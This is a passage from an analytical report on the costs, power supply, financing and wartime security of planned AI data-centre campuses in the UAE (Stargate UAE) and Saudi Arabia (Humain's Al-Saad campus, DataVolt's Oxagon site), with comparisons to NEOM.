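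Wood Mackenzie forecasts that all data centres in the UAE will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The additional 3 TWh is equivalent to a steady load of about 340 MW, enough for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE and little else. The full first gigawatt would use 8.8 TWh a year before cooling. IT Business Net argues that the forecast reflects ordinary demand from banks, telecoms companies and cloud services, in which case it leaves out most of the campus. Otherwise, Wood Mackenzie must expect most of the campus to be unbuilt or idle in 2030.

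The Emirati energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, acknowledged the problem twelve days after the unveiling. He said of demand from data centres, "It's overwhelming. I can tell you, even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

State-backed companies are building two power projects with data centres in mind:

- The Al Dhafra gas plant will have a capacity of 1 GW and cost about 3.6 billion dirhams, or $980 million. The energy newsletter MEES gives 2027 as its opening date. The Abu Dhabi utility TAQA owns the plant and has a 24-year contract to sell the power to EWEC, the emirate's state electricity buyer.
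- The "round-the-clock" solar project combines 5.2 GW of panels with batteries that store 19 gigawatt-hours, so that it can deliver a constant 1 GW day and night. The state-owned renewable energy company Masdar broke ground in October 2025 and also aims to open it in 2027. At the launch, EWEC's chief executive named AI among the industries it would supply, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President witnesses launch of world’s first 24/7 Solar PV* (2025).

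If both projects sent all their power to the campus, they could run Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, including its cooling, but would cover only about a third of the 5.9 GW the full campus might draw. The original announcement also lists nuclear power, but other customers already use the output of the country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, which has a capacity of about 5.6 GW.

Solar power alone is unlikely to fill the gap. Supplying 5.9 GW the same way as the round-the-clock project would take about 31 GW of panels and 112 gigawatt-hours of batteries. EWEC is targeting just over 17.5 GW of total solar capacity in 2030, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide to the power industry. The energy ministry expects more than 22 GW of clean capacity nationwide by 2031 (Rahman, *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*, 2025), but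 homes and factories will need much of that.

Most of the remaining power would probably come from gas. MEED's *Abu Dhabi plans 5GW gas-fired projects* reported plans for new plants with roughly the same capacity as the campus. ADNOC Gas, part of the state oil company, estimates that 5 GW of AI demand would require an extra billion cubic feet of gas a day.

Gas plants would add little to the campus's capital cost of $190 billion. At Al Dhafra's price, 5.9 GW of capacity would cost about $5.8 billion, or 3 percent of that total. But Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, which is cheap to build but burns more fuel than a combined-cycle plant for the same output. Round-the-clock solar costs much more to build. Al Dhafra and the solar project belong to a 36 billion dirham ($9.8 billion) energy programme, according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*. Subtracting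 the gas plant's cost leaves at most $8.8 billion for a gigawatt of constant solar power, and some of that may pay for other equipment. At that price, 5.9 GW would cost up to $52 billion, more than a quarter of the campus's capital cost.

The Emirati state would carry much of this cost even if foreign tenants paid for the chips. Regulation generally stops data centre operators in the region from buying power directly from an independent plant, as Chambers explains, although in Abu Dhabi they can get a licence to generate their own. Usually, EWEC signs the long-term contract and state-backed companies build the plant, mostly with bank loans. If the tenants never arrived, these companies would be left with the plants. That would be less damaging than a gigawatt of unused chips, because the UAE's other electricity demand is growing and could absorb some of the power.

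### The attacks and the threat to Stargate UAE

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, Iranian drones had "directly struck" two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, according to its cloud division, and another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the equipment.

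Amazon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Six months later, the company's website still listed disruptions to its cloud services in the region, The Straits Times reported. A few drones can therefore keep a data centre out of use long after a raid ends.

On 3 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video about Stargate UAE that threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The video moved from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reported that Iran had also recently named 18 technology companies as "legitimate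 targets", including G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE.

A ceasefire followed within a week, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the danger remained because Iran had already hit commercial data centres and American and allied forces increasingly rely on AI infrastructure for military decisions. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed missile strikes on two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, in Zallaq and Askar, and accused the company of supporting US military operations. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reported that European satellite images examined by Bloomberg showed damage. The United States and Iran exchanged further strikes shortly before 5 September, according to a Bloomberg story in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر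 الحرب* (2026).

Iran does not appear to have hit the Abu Dhabi campus. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work there continued through the war, with measures to protect the workers during the worst fighting. But two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. An attack in April would mainly have destroyed unfinished buildings, but once the chips are in place, each 200 MW of capacity will hold more than $5 billion of servers and network equipment.

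### The reported redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September six people familiar with the matter told Reuters the UAE was revising the 5 GW project, according to The Straits Times. Four said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Two expected only the first phase to stay at the original site and the rest to go to several other locations.

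Three sources said planners were adding air defences to the campus's design, including drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Officials were also considering underground buildings. Two people said facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, so this would move part of the project out of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. One source mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

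G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. This is consistent with what the sources said. Work on the first phase can go ahead as planned while officials redesign the rest, and "review" could truthfully describe moving four fifths of the project.

The report seems broadly credible, given the number of sources and the clear military reason for a change. The details are less certain. The sources, who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions, all spoke anonymously. Reuters could not determine how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes might affect costs and timelines.

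Neither the UAE government nor G42 appears to have announced a decision since then. On 26 October EconoTimes, citing G42, still described a 5 GW campus on ten square miles. This is only weak evidence that the original layout has survived, because such descriptions often repeat the launch announcement. Khazna, the developer, told Bloomberg in September that it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence as a result of the war.

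Foreign partners may be more cautious than Khazna suggests. OpenAI has reduced its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, and the Abu Dhabi campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In the same story, Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, expected large cloud companies to spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He warned that without long-term commitments from those companies, the Gulf projects could become expensive buildings with no servers inside. On Epoch AI's figures, the buildings for 5 GW would cost about $60 billion, or 9 percent of UAE GDP, and the servers and networks would cost another $130 billion.

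### What separate sites do to the comparison with the ceiling

If the UAE builds all 5 GW but spreads it across several sites, national spending need not change much, but the largest site will cost far less. The table compares three layouts at $38 billion per gigawatt. The single-site layout comes from the announced plan, and the other two are illustrations.

| Layout of the 5 GW | Total cost | Cost of the largest site | Largest site as a share of the $320 billion ceiling | Largest site as a share of UAE GDP |
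|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | $190 billion | $190 billion | 59% | 29% |
| 2 GW at the original site, smaller sites elsewhere | $190 billion | $76 billion | 24% | 11% |
| Five sites of 1 GW | $190 billion | $38 billion | 12% | 5.7% |

The layout with five equal sites fits Reuters' report best. Its sources expected the first phase, which Reuters described as the 1 GW cluster, to stay where it is and the rest to be split among several locations. No site in the UAE would then cost more than about an eighth of the ceiling, even though the country would be spending as much on AI data centres as before.

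The total could also rise, because stronger walls, excavation and duplicate cooling would add to the cost of buildings and utility works, which is $12 billion per gigawatt. If the redesign raised that cost by 50% for the last 4 GW, the total would increase by $24 billion to $214 billion. Interceptors and jamming equipment would add further costs, but the military might pay for them, and they would then not appear in the project's accounts.

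Spreading the sites out also has a military drawback. Interceptors that guard one campus can protect all 5 GW, whereas five distant sites need five sets of defences or have thinner cover. Each successful strike destroys less when the sites are separate, but distance does not prevent hits. Iran damaged two separate Amazon facilities in the UAE in the same wave of attacks. Underground halls are harder to damage, but they still have to release heat at the surface, so cooling equipment and substations would remain exposed.

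The same calculation is much less favourable for a Gulf state considering spending past the ceiling at one site. An 8.4 GW site in the UAE would expose about $320 billion, almost half the country's annual GDP, to a single attack. The original purpose of the Abu Dhabi campus gives little reason to take that risk, because cloud companies can serve customers across the region about as well from five sites as from one.

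The main reason to keep the chips together is training, because they have to exchange results constantly during a run. But developers can split a run between data centres, as Google did for its first Gemini models in 2023. Distance would be a minor obstacle within the UAE, because light takes about a millisecond to travel through 200 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah. Building enough network capacity between the sites would be harder. With that capacity, the 100-day run on all 5 GW, at about $13.6 billion, would still be possible if no site cost more than $38 billion. Without it, the largest run would be limited to one gigawatt and cost about $2.7 billion, less than 1 percent of the ceiling.

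## Humain's six-gigawatt programme in Saudi Arabia

Humain plans to build 6 GW of capacity on a single site east of Riyadh, which would be the largest AI campus planned in the Gulf if the UAE spreads its five gigawatts over several sites. Humain also has a national target of about the same size for all its data centres, and news reports often conflate the two. The campus is the appropriate project to compare with the single-site spending ceiling, while the national target is a better measure of the burden on the Saudi economy.

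### Targets for 2030 and 2034

In a May 2025 interview with the Financial Times, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he was aiming for 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *PIF-Backed Humain has a USD 77 bn data center plan* (2025). In October he announced a plan for about 6 GW (Saba and Ramadan, 2025, *Saudi AI firm Humain unveils 6 gigawatt data centre plan*). The targets were nearly the same in September 2026, at 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Humain said then that the Iran war had not delayed its timeline.

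Some reports give faster schedules. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) gives a goal of 3 GW by 2030. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written partly with AI, gives 6 GW by the same year in *HUMAIN seeks $2.5 billion* (2026). The lower figure is better sourced, because Amin gave it and Humain has kept to it for more than a year.

Data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data that Hancock cites. Humain would have to build about four times the 2026 total, or 1.9 GW, by 2030 and 14 times that total by 2034.

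### The single sites

Apart from the 6 GW campus, Humain has announced at least six projects with partners or contractors:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, plans a 500 MW data centre with Humain that will use Nvidia chips. Musk announced it at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The first phase is only 50 MW, as Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported.
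- Amazon's cloud division plans an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). At two to three kilowatts per chip, they would draw 300 to 450 MW, or less if many of them are Amazon's own designs.
- AirTrunk, a developer that Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund own, is working with Humain on an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk data centre* (2026) gives the size of their project.
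- Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Riyadh contractor, won an enlarged contract in August 2026 to design and build 250 MW instead of 50 MW, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reported.
- Together AI, an American cloud company, has agreed to partner with Humain on a 250 MW centre, according to Middle East AI News.
- DataVolt, a Saudi developer, is building 100 MW with Humain at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026).

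Together these projects come to roughly 1.7 GW, nearly all of the 2030 target. Humain also has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 1 GW by 2030, and a plan with Nvidia for up to 500 MW over five years. With the 6 GW campus, the total is more than 9 GW, well above what Humain says it will have in 2034. Either some of the announcements cover the same capacity or Humain does not expect to complete them all. AMD and Nvidia supply chips, which could go into buildings that MIS or another contractor builds, and some of those buildings may be on the campus.

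The xAI project appears to be an example of this overlap. EnterpriseAM reported that in May 2025, six months before Musk's announcement, Amin described a first data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips that would start at 50 MW and grow to 500 MW. The xAI project has the same two sizes, so xAI may have signed up as the tenant for capacity Humain was already planning. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the first phase would cost about $1.9 billion. The full 500 MW would cost $19 billion, or 1.4 percent of Saudi GDP and 6 percent of the ceiling.

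### The campus at Al-Saad

Humain's large campus is in Al-Saad. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) places it in east Riyadh, while *Humain*, an entry in the MEED Projects database, places it about 130 km east of the city. These descriptions are compatible if "east Riyadh" means the wider region. The site covers 24 square kilometres, slightly less than the Abu Dhabi site, and has six 1 GW plots. Humain plans to develop two plots in the first phase and four in the second. The MEED Projects entry lists the 6 GW as IT load, so cooling and losses would add to the campus's total power demand.

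In May 2026 Humain asked construction firms for proposals to build the shared infrastructure through early contractor involvement, a procedure in which firms submit methods and designs before the client picks one team to do the work. Humain had picked its contractor by 24 September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The tender covers roads, water, sewage, drainage, fire protection, fibre-optic cables and an electrical network, but not data halls or chips. A headline about a contract for a "6GW data centre campus" can therefore mislead, since the contractor is preparing the land on which Humain may later build 6 GW.

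The electrical equipment in the tender is also too small for 6 GW. The bulk supply point, its main connection to the grid, has a capacity of 2,000 megavolt-amperes and can deliver at most 2 GW, slightly less than the first two plots would need at full load with cooling. The tender also lists two substations of 500 and 200 megavolt-amperes. Even if these had a separate supply, the total would be less than half of what six full plots need. Humain would have to order much more grid equipment before it could use the other four plots.

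The first data centre building at Al-Saad is still out to tender. In October Humain sought a contractor for a 100 MW facility, one sixtieth of the planned campus, with an option to expand it to 200 MW (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Earlier that month, an Egyptian and Indian joint venture won a contract to build a data centre in Riyadh for Humain (MEED, *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal*, 2026). That contract is worth about $200 million, which probably covers a few tens of megawatts at most.

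The published dates for the campus are hard to reconcile with this. Middle East AI News reported that construction began in March 2026 and that the first phase would deliver 1 GW by or in 2027, though the two plots in that phase add up to 2 GW. MEED Projects still listed progress as zero in May, so any work in March was probably site preparation. If a 100 MW building takes the year and a half expected for Stargate UAE's first buildings, one contracted in early 2027 would open in mid-2028, so reaching 1 GW in 2027 looks impossible.

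MEED Projects gives November 2029 as the completion date. This more likely refers to the infrastructure or the first phase than to all 6 GW, which would give Humain more than three times its national target for 2030 at this one site.

If Humain filled all six plots, the campus would come closer to the ceiling on a single site than any other announced Gulf project, but it would still be 2.4 GW short. A 100-day training run using every chip on the campus would cost about $16 billion, or 5 percent of the ceiling. A single attack could also reach equipment and buildings worth 17 percent of Saudi GDP.

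### Does the $77 billion include chips?

Reports on Humain often put the total cost at $77 billion. The figure comes from a May 2025 Financial Times interview in which Amin said the build-out would cost about that much "at current market rates", according to EnterpriseAM. For 6.6 GW, that is $11.7 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for a site without servers and networks.

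Humain's later contracts offer a check on what a Saudi data centre costs. The table sets them beside Amin's estimate.

| Project | Price | Capacity | Price per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin's estimate for 2034 | $77 billion | 6.6 GW | $11.7 billion |
| AirTrunk, initial investment | $3 billion | 250 MW | $12 billion |
| First building at Al-Saad, estimated contract | $1 billion | 100 MW | $10 billion |
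| MIS design and construction contract | $2.34 billion | 250 MW | $9.4 billion |
| Al-Saad campus, MEED Projects' value | $47.9 billion | 6 GW | $8.0 billion |
| AMD and Humain's computing programme | up to $10 billion | 500 MW | up to $20 billion |

AlgeriaTech (2026) cites Bloomberg for the value of the MIS contract, which covers design and construction. The $1 billion for Al-Saad covers engineering, procurement and construction. MEED Projects lists electrical, telecom and security systems among the things the $47.9 billion pays for, but no servers. The AirTrunk price is less certain, because Bloomberg and MEED reported the money and the capacity separately, and the $3 billion may not match the 250 MW. If the $1 billion at Al-Saad already includes the optional second 100 MW, construction there would cost only $5 billion per gigawatt.

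The AMD programme is the most useful comparison. On 13 May 2025, about two weeks before Amin's figure appeared, AMD (2025) announced that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 MW of AI computing capacity. At that price, 6.6 GW would cost $132 billion. Humain's November 2026 chip loan provides $293 million for about 25 MW, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt, the same as Amin's estimate, and lenders seldom cover the full price of what they finance. If chips alone cost at least that much, Amin's estimate would leave nothing for the buildings.

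If the $77 billion covers 6.6 GW, it almost certainly excludes chips. But it could also be the price of the first 1.9 GW with chips, which would be $40.5 billion per gigawatt, only about 7 percent above Epoch AI's full cost. The arithmetic fits either reading, but EnterpriseAM gives the figure straight after the 2034 target and calls it the cost of the build-out, which favours 6.6 GW.

The full cost is similar under either interpretation. If Amin was pricing 6.6 GW of buildings, adding servers and networks at Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt brings the total to $249 billion. If he was pricing 1.9 GW with chips, his cost per gigawatt gives $267 billion for 6.6 GW. Using $38 billion per gigawatt for all 6.6 GW gives $251 billion.

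| What the cost covers | Cost | Share of Saudi GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programme, 6.6 GW, without chips | $77 billion | 5.7% | 0.24% |
| National programme, 6.6 GW, with chips | $251 billion | 18.7% | 0.77% |
| Al-Saad campus, 6 GW, without chips | $48 billion | 3.6% | 0.15% |
| Al-Saad campus, 6 GW, with chips | $228 billion | 17.0% | 0.70% |
| 2030 target, 1.9 GW, with chips | $72 billion | 5.4% | 0.22% |

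Anyone who takes $77 billion as the full price will therefore understate the programme by more than two thirds.

The schedule also pushes most of the cost into the 2030s. Building 1.9 GW between mid-2025 and the end of 2030 would cost an average of about $13 billion a year, or 1 percent of Saudi Arabia's 2026 GDP. The remaining 4.7 GW would have to be built in the following four years, at about $45 billion a year, or 3.3 percent of the same GDP. These averages exclude the cost of replacing the first chips, many of which would be due for replacement by then.

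### Where Humain's money comes from

PIF does not seem to have disclosed how much capital it initially gave Humain. The nearest public figure is in *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, which states that PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI-related ventures, including Humain. PIF has not necessarily paid out this money, and other companies will get some of it. If Humain received all $40 billion, it could pay for about 1 GW of capacity, including chips.

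Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, now owns Humain jointly with PIF. The two signed a non-binding agreement in October 2025 for Aramco to acquire "a significant minority stake". The deal closed on 1 November 2026, leaving Aramco with 49 percent and PIF with 51 percent, according to Nexithon Technologies. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The cash alone would value Humain at about $5.4 billion. The assets raise that valuation, but it is unclear by how much. The cash would pay for about 70 MW of capacity, including chips.

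A week later Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, for up to $667 million. They follow a non-binding framework from January, worth up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW (Arab News, *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*, 2026). The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of future IT capacity. The smaller one, up to $293 million, pays for chips for about 25 MW. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks for 25 MW would cost $650 million, so the smaller loan would cover about 45 percent of that cost.

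Nexithon Technologies interprets the loans as a bet that power connections, more than chips, will hold back Saudi data centres, and warns that the state could end up with idle capacity. The bet seems fairly cheap, because the grid loan is 1 percent of the full cost of a gigawatt and other users might eventually need the lines and substations if tenants never arrived. Buying a gigawatt's worth of servers in advance would put about $26 billion at risk. Infra's published rules also require customers to have signed, or be close to signing, for at least half of a project's capacity when the financing closes, but it is not clear whether the grid loan had to meet that test.

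In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Middle East AI News, that Humain was planning a $2.5 billion fund for Saudi data centres, open to domestic and foreign investors. BSF Capital, a Riyadh investment bank, would manage the fund once the Saudi market regulator approved it, which was expected to take two to three months. The money would help finance the 250 MW that MIS is building under a $2.34 billion contract. The fund would be large enough to cover that contract, with about $160 million left for equipment. Servers and networks for 250 MW would cost another $6.5 billion, which Humain, its tenants or other lenders would have to provide.

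Amin also aims to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. The state has funded most of the company's growth so far. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been explicit about wanting its companies to draw less on the state. A listing would bring in permanent capital and could make borrowing cheaper. But Davis pointed out that in 2029 Humain would be listing in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come. By its own targets, the company would have less than a third of its planned capacity at that point.

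Humain also plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which may launch by the end of 2026. Amin said the fund would invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. Part of the demand for Humain's computers may therefore come from companies it has funded. Rent from those customers would be weaker evidence of a market than rent from Amazon or xAI.

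Aramco's cash, the Infra loans, the planned fund and AirTrunk's initial investment total about $8.8 billion. That is 12 percent of the cost of the 2030 target and 3.5 percent of the cost of 6.6 GW, both including chips. PIF's own contribution and the AMD programme would increase these shares, but the fund has not yet raised its money and Humain may not draw the loans in full. On present evidence, Humain can expect enough money for a few hundred megawatts of buildings and far fewer megawatts of chips. Most of the programme depends on tenants bringing their own chips, or on PIF and Aramco paying much more than they have so far.

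### Capacity running and on order

Humain's first target was to open two data centres, in Riyadh and in Dammam on the Gulf coast, in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). By that autumn it had much less capacity running. On 31 August AMD (2026) announced that a cluster of its MI355X chips was in production in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online* reported that Amin expected Humain to deploy 13,000 AMD chips during the year. At about three kilowatts each, the rate in Humain's Nvidia plans, those chips would need about 40 MW.

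Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips at about the same time and plans to expand it to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Together the two systems probably use less than 75 MW now.

On 22 October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. Blackwell Ultra chips are due from the fourth quarter of 2026 and the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Humain gave no contract value. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks for 84 MW would cost about $2.2 billion, and the buildings another $1 billion.

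The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the 84 MW expansion is for an unnamed American customer. The first phase of the xAI project is the same size, but so are the first phases of several other Humain plans. The remaining 34 MW is close to the planned size of Humain's Nvidia cloud, so the expansion may partly repeat that earlier plan. Delivery depends on American export licences, which Saudi Arabia still needs for advanced chips.

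| Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Size | Share of the 1.9 GW target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD chips due in 2026 | Partly or fully running | about 40 MW | 2% |
| Nvidia expansion | Deliveries planned from late 2026 into 2027 | up to 84 MW | 4% |
| AMD and Cisco's next phase | Planned from 2027 | up to 250 MW | 13% |
| MIS data centres | Design and construction awarded | 250 MW | 13% |
| First building at Al-Saad | Out to tender | 100 MW | 5% |

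The first three rows are chips and the last two are buildings that could hold them, so adding the rows together could count the same capacity twice. If every chip listed arrives, Humain will have about 375 MW of computers, a fifth of its target of 1.9 GW by the end of 2030. To reach that target, it would have to open roughly 460 MW in each of the next four years, about as much as all the data centres in Saudi Arabia provided at the start of 2026.

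## Oxagon and NEOM: an earlier Saudi plan priced as a large share of GDP

In October 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced NEOM, a planned city and industrial region on the Red Sea coast, at a cost of $500 billion. The state, PIF, and Saudi and foreign private investors were to fund it. Saudi GDP in 2017 was about $690 billion as measured then, or $715 billion after later revisions, so NEOM's announced cost was 70 to 73 percent of GDP. Humain's 6 GW campus would cost much less, at 17 percent of 2026 GDP including chips.

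The same $500 billion is only 37 percent of Saudi GDP in 2026, because the economy has grown in dollar terms. For the AI campuses, how much of that money has been spent matters more than this percentage.

### What NEOM has spent and what it has dropped

NEOM does not appear to have published its total spending, but PIF's accounts give a rough idea of the scale. PIF (2026) reported investing just over $199 billion inside Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2025. That would have covered 40 percent of NEOM's announced cost if all of it had gone to NEOM, but PIF was also paying for many other companies and developments in those years.

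PIF's valuation of its "giga-projects", the Saudi term for its largest developments, points to a much lower figure. Zawya's *Saudi gigaprojects take $8bln hit in reality check for diversification efforts* reported that PIF valued them at a combined 211 billion riyals ($56 billion) at the end of 2024, down from 241 billion riyals a year earlier. Semafor's *Saudi’s PIF takes $8 billion writedown on megaprojects* (2025) put the number of projects at five and linked the write-down to spiralling costs and lower oil prices. Book value can understate spending, because it falls when an owner writes down an asset and may leave out work that NEOM paid for with borrowed money. Still, $56 billion for five projects suggests spending on NEOM is in the tens of billions of dollars.

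A press figure is consistent with this, though it is weak evidence. 24 Orë's *Si dhe pse dështoi megaprojekti prej 9 trilionë dollarësh në Arabinë Saudite* (2026), from an Albanian news site, reports that more than $50 billion has been spent on a Saudi megaproject with a full price of $9 trillion. That price is close to the $8.8 trillion that an internal NEOM audit, leaked in 2025, gave as the cost of finishing everything by 2080. If $50 billion is about right, NEOM has in nine years spent a tenth of the $500 billion announced. The audit also suggests that $500 billion was never a realistic budget for the planned city.

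By late 2026 PIF had cut back or delayed several of NEOM's best-known parts:

- The Line was to be a pair of mirrored skyscrapers about 170 km long. PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, confirmed in April 2026 that it was no longer a priority and was not vital before 2030, the original target for its first phase, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026). In June the Lithuanian news site Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* (2026) reported a halt of at least four years.
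- NEOM Stadium, a 46,000-seat arena inside The Line, was to host matches at the 2034 football World Cup. Two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had shelved it indefinitely. MEED Projects lists it as on hold, at an expected cost of $2.5 billion.
- Trojena, a mountain resort, was to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games. The Saudi government announced in January 2026 that the unfinished resort would not be able to do so, according to Steptoe's *Endgame 2030*.

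Al-Rumayyan denied that PIF had cancelled any projects. That may be formally true, but a project on hold for years adds little to spending in the meantime.

Observers disagree about what the retreat means. Shihabi (2026), in *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, accepts that the original concept risked getting ahead of its execution but sees the willingness to change course as a strength. Kern (2026), in *Wie Saudi-Arabiens Megaprojekte zur Billionenfalle wurden*, blames bad incentives, a lack of investors and dependence on oil. Shihabi is probably right that stopping was better than continuing to spend on The Line. But when a government is quick to abandon an expensive plan, forecasters have less reason to treat its next announcement as a commitment.

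### The data centre campus at Oxagon

Part of the money that once went to giga-projects is now going to investments with quicker returns, including AI data centres. In February 2025, NEOM announced an agreement with DataVolt for a 1.5 GW AI campus at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial district (NEOM, 2025). DataVolt, which two wealthy Saudi families founded through their firm Vision Invest, would invest an initial $5 billion in a first phase due to operate by 2028. Oxagon would lease it the land.

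The announcement did not give the size of the first phase, but three months later MEED's *Saudi Arabia's DataVolt signs $20bn US chips deal* (2025) put it at 300 MW, out of a slightly smaller total of 1.4 GW. That figure matches Data Center Dynamics' *DataVolt plans 1.5GW data center campus in Neom's Oxagon*, which reported that DataVolt had committed more than $5 billion to about 300 MW in the kingdom. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the whole 1.5 GW as the first phase, due by 2028. That looks like a mistake, since $5 billion for 1.5 GW would be $3.3 billion per gigawatt, too little even for empty buildings.

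On 31 August 2026 Humain joined the project and the two companies announced the start of construction. The first phase is now 360 MW, but they are building only 100 MW of it. NEOM expects that part to be available in 2028 and gave no date for the other 260 MW. The original schedule had 300 MW running by 2028, so the capacity due that year has fallen by two thirds even though the planned first phase has grown. The energy plan is also vaguer, since the ambition in 2025 was to run the campus entirely on renewable power and the plan announced in 2026 is only to "integrate renewable energy sources".

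DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, hopes to finish earlier. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, reported a target of 13 months for the 100 MW, or completion in October 2027. Nanda said this would be the world's fastest construction of such a facility, which is a reason to give the 2028 date more weight. Martin also reported that the building would cost around $1 billion and that DataVolt was close to securing the financing. This means construction started before the company had all the money.

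The $1 billion for 100 MW almost certainly excludes chips. It equals $10 billion per gigawatt, below the $12 billion that Epoch AI estimates for buildings, land and utility works alone. With servers and networks, 100 MW would cost about $3.8 billion on Epoch AI's figures. DataVolt also has a $20 billion agreement with Supermicro, an American server maker, for AI chip systems in Saudi Arabia and the United States. It would not need that agreement if its construction budgets already covered those systems. At Epoch AI's prices, $20 billion would buy enough systems for about 770 MW, though not all of them would go to Oxagon.

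Tenants could supply some of the chips. In October Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power, signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW, half of the initial capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026), describes this as renting space in the data centre. Nebius would then probably install its own servers, and the Saudi companies would pay much less than the full $3.8 billion. Nanda said DataVolt would sell all 1.5 GW to customers abroad. If it succeeds, rent from foreign customers will repay much of the cost, whereas The Line never had such income.

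How much of the campus is under construction depends on what one compares it with:

| Comparison | Under construction | Announced | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current first phase | 100 MW | 360 MW | 28% |
| Whole campus | 100 MW | 1,500 MW | 6.7% |
| DataVolt's initial investment | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Whole campus, with chips | $1 billion | $57 billion | 1.8% |

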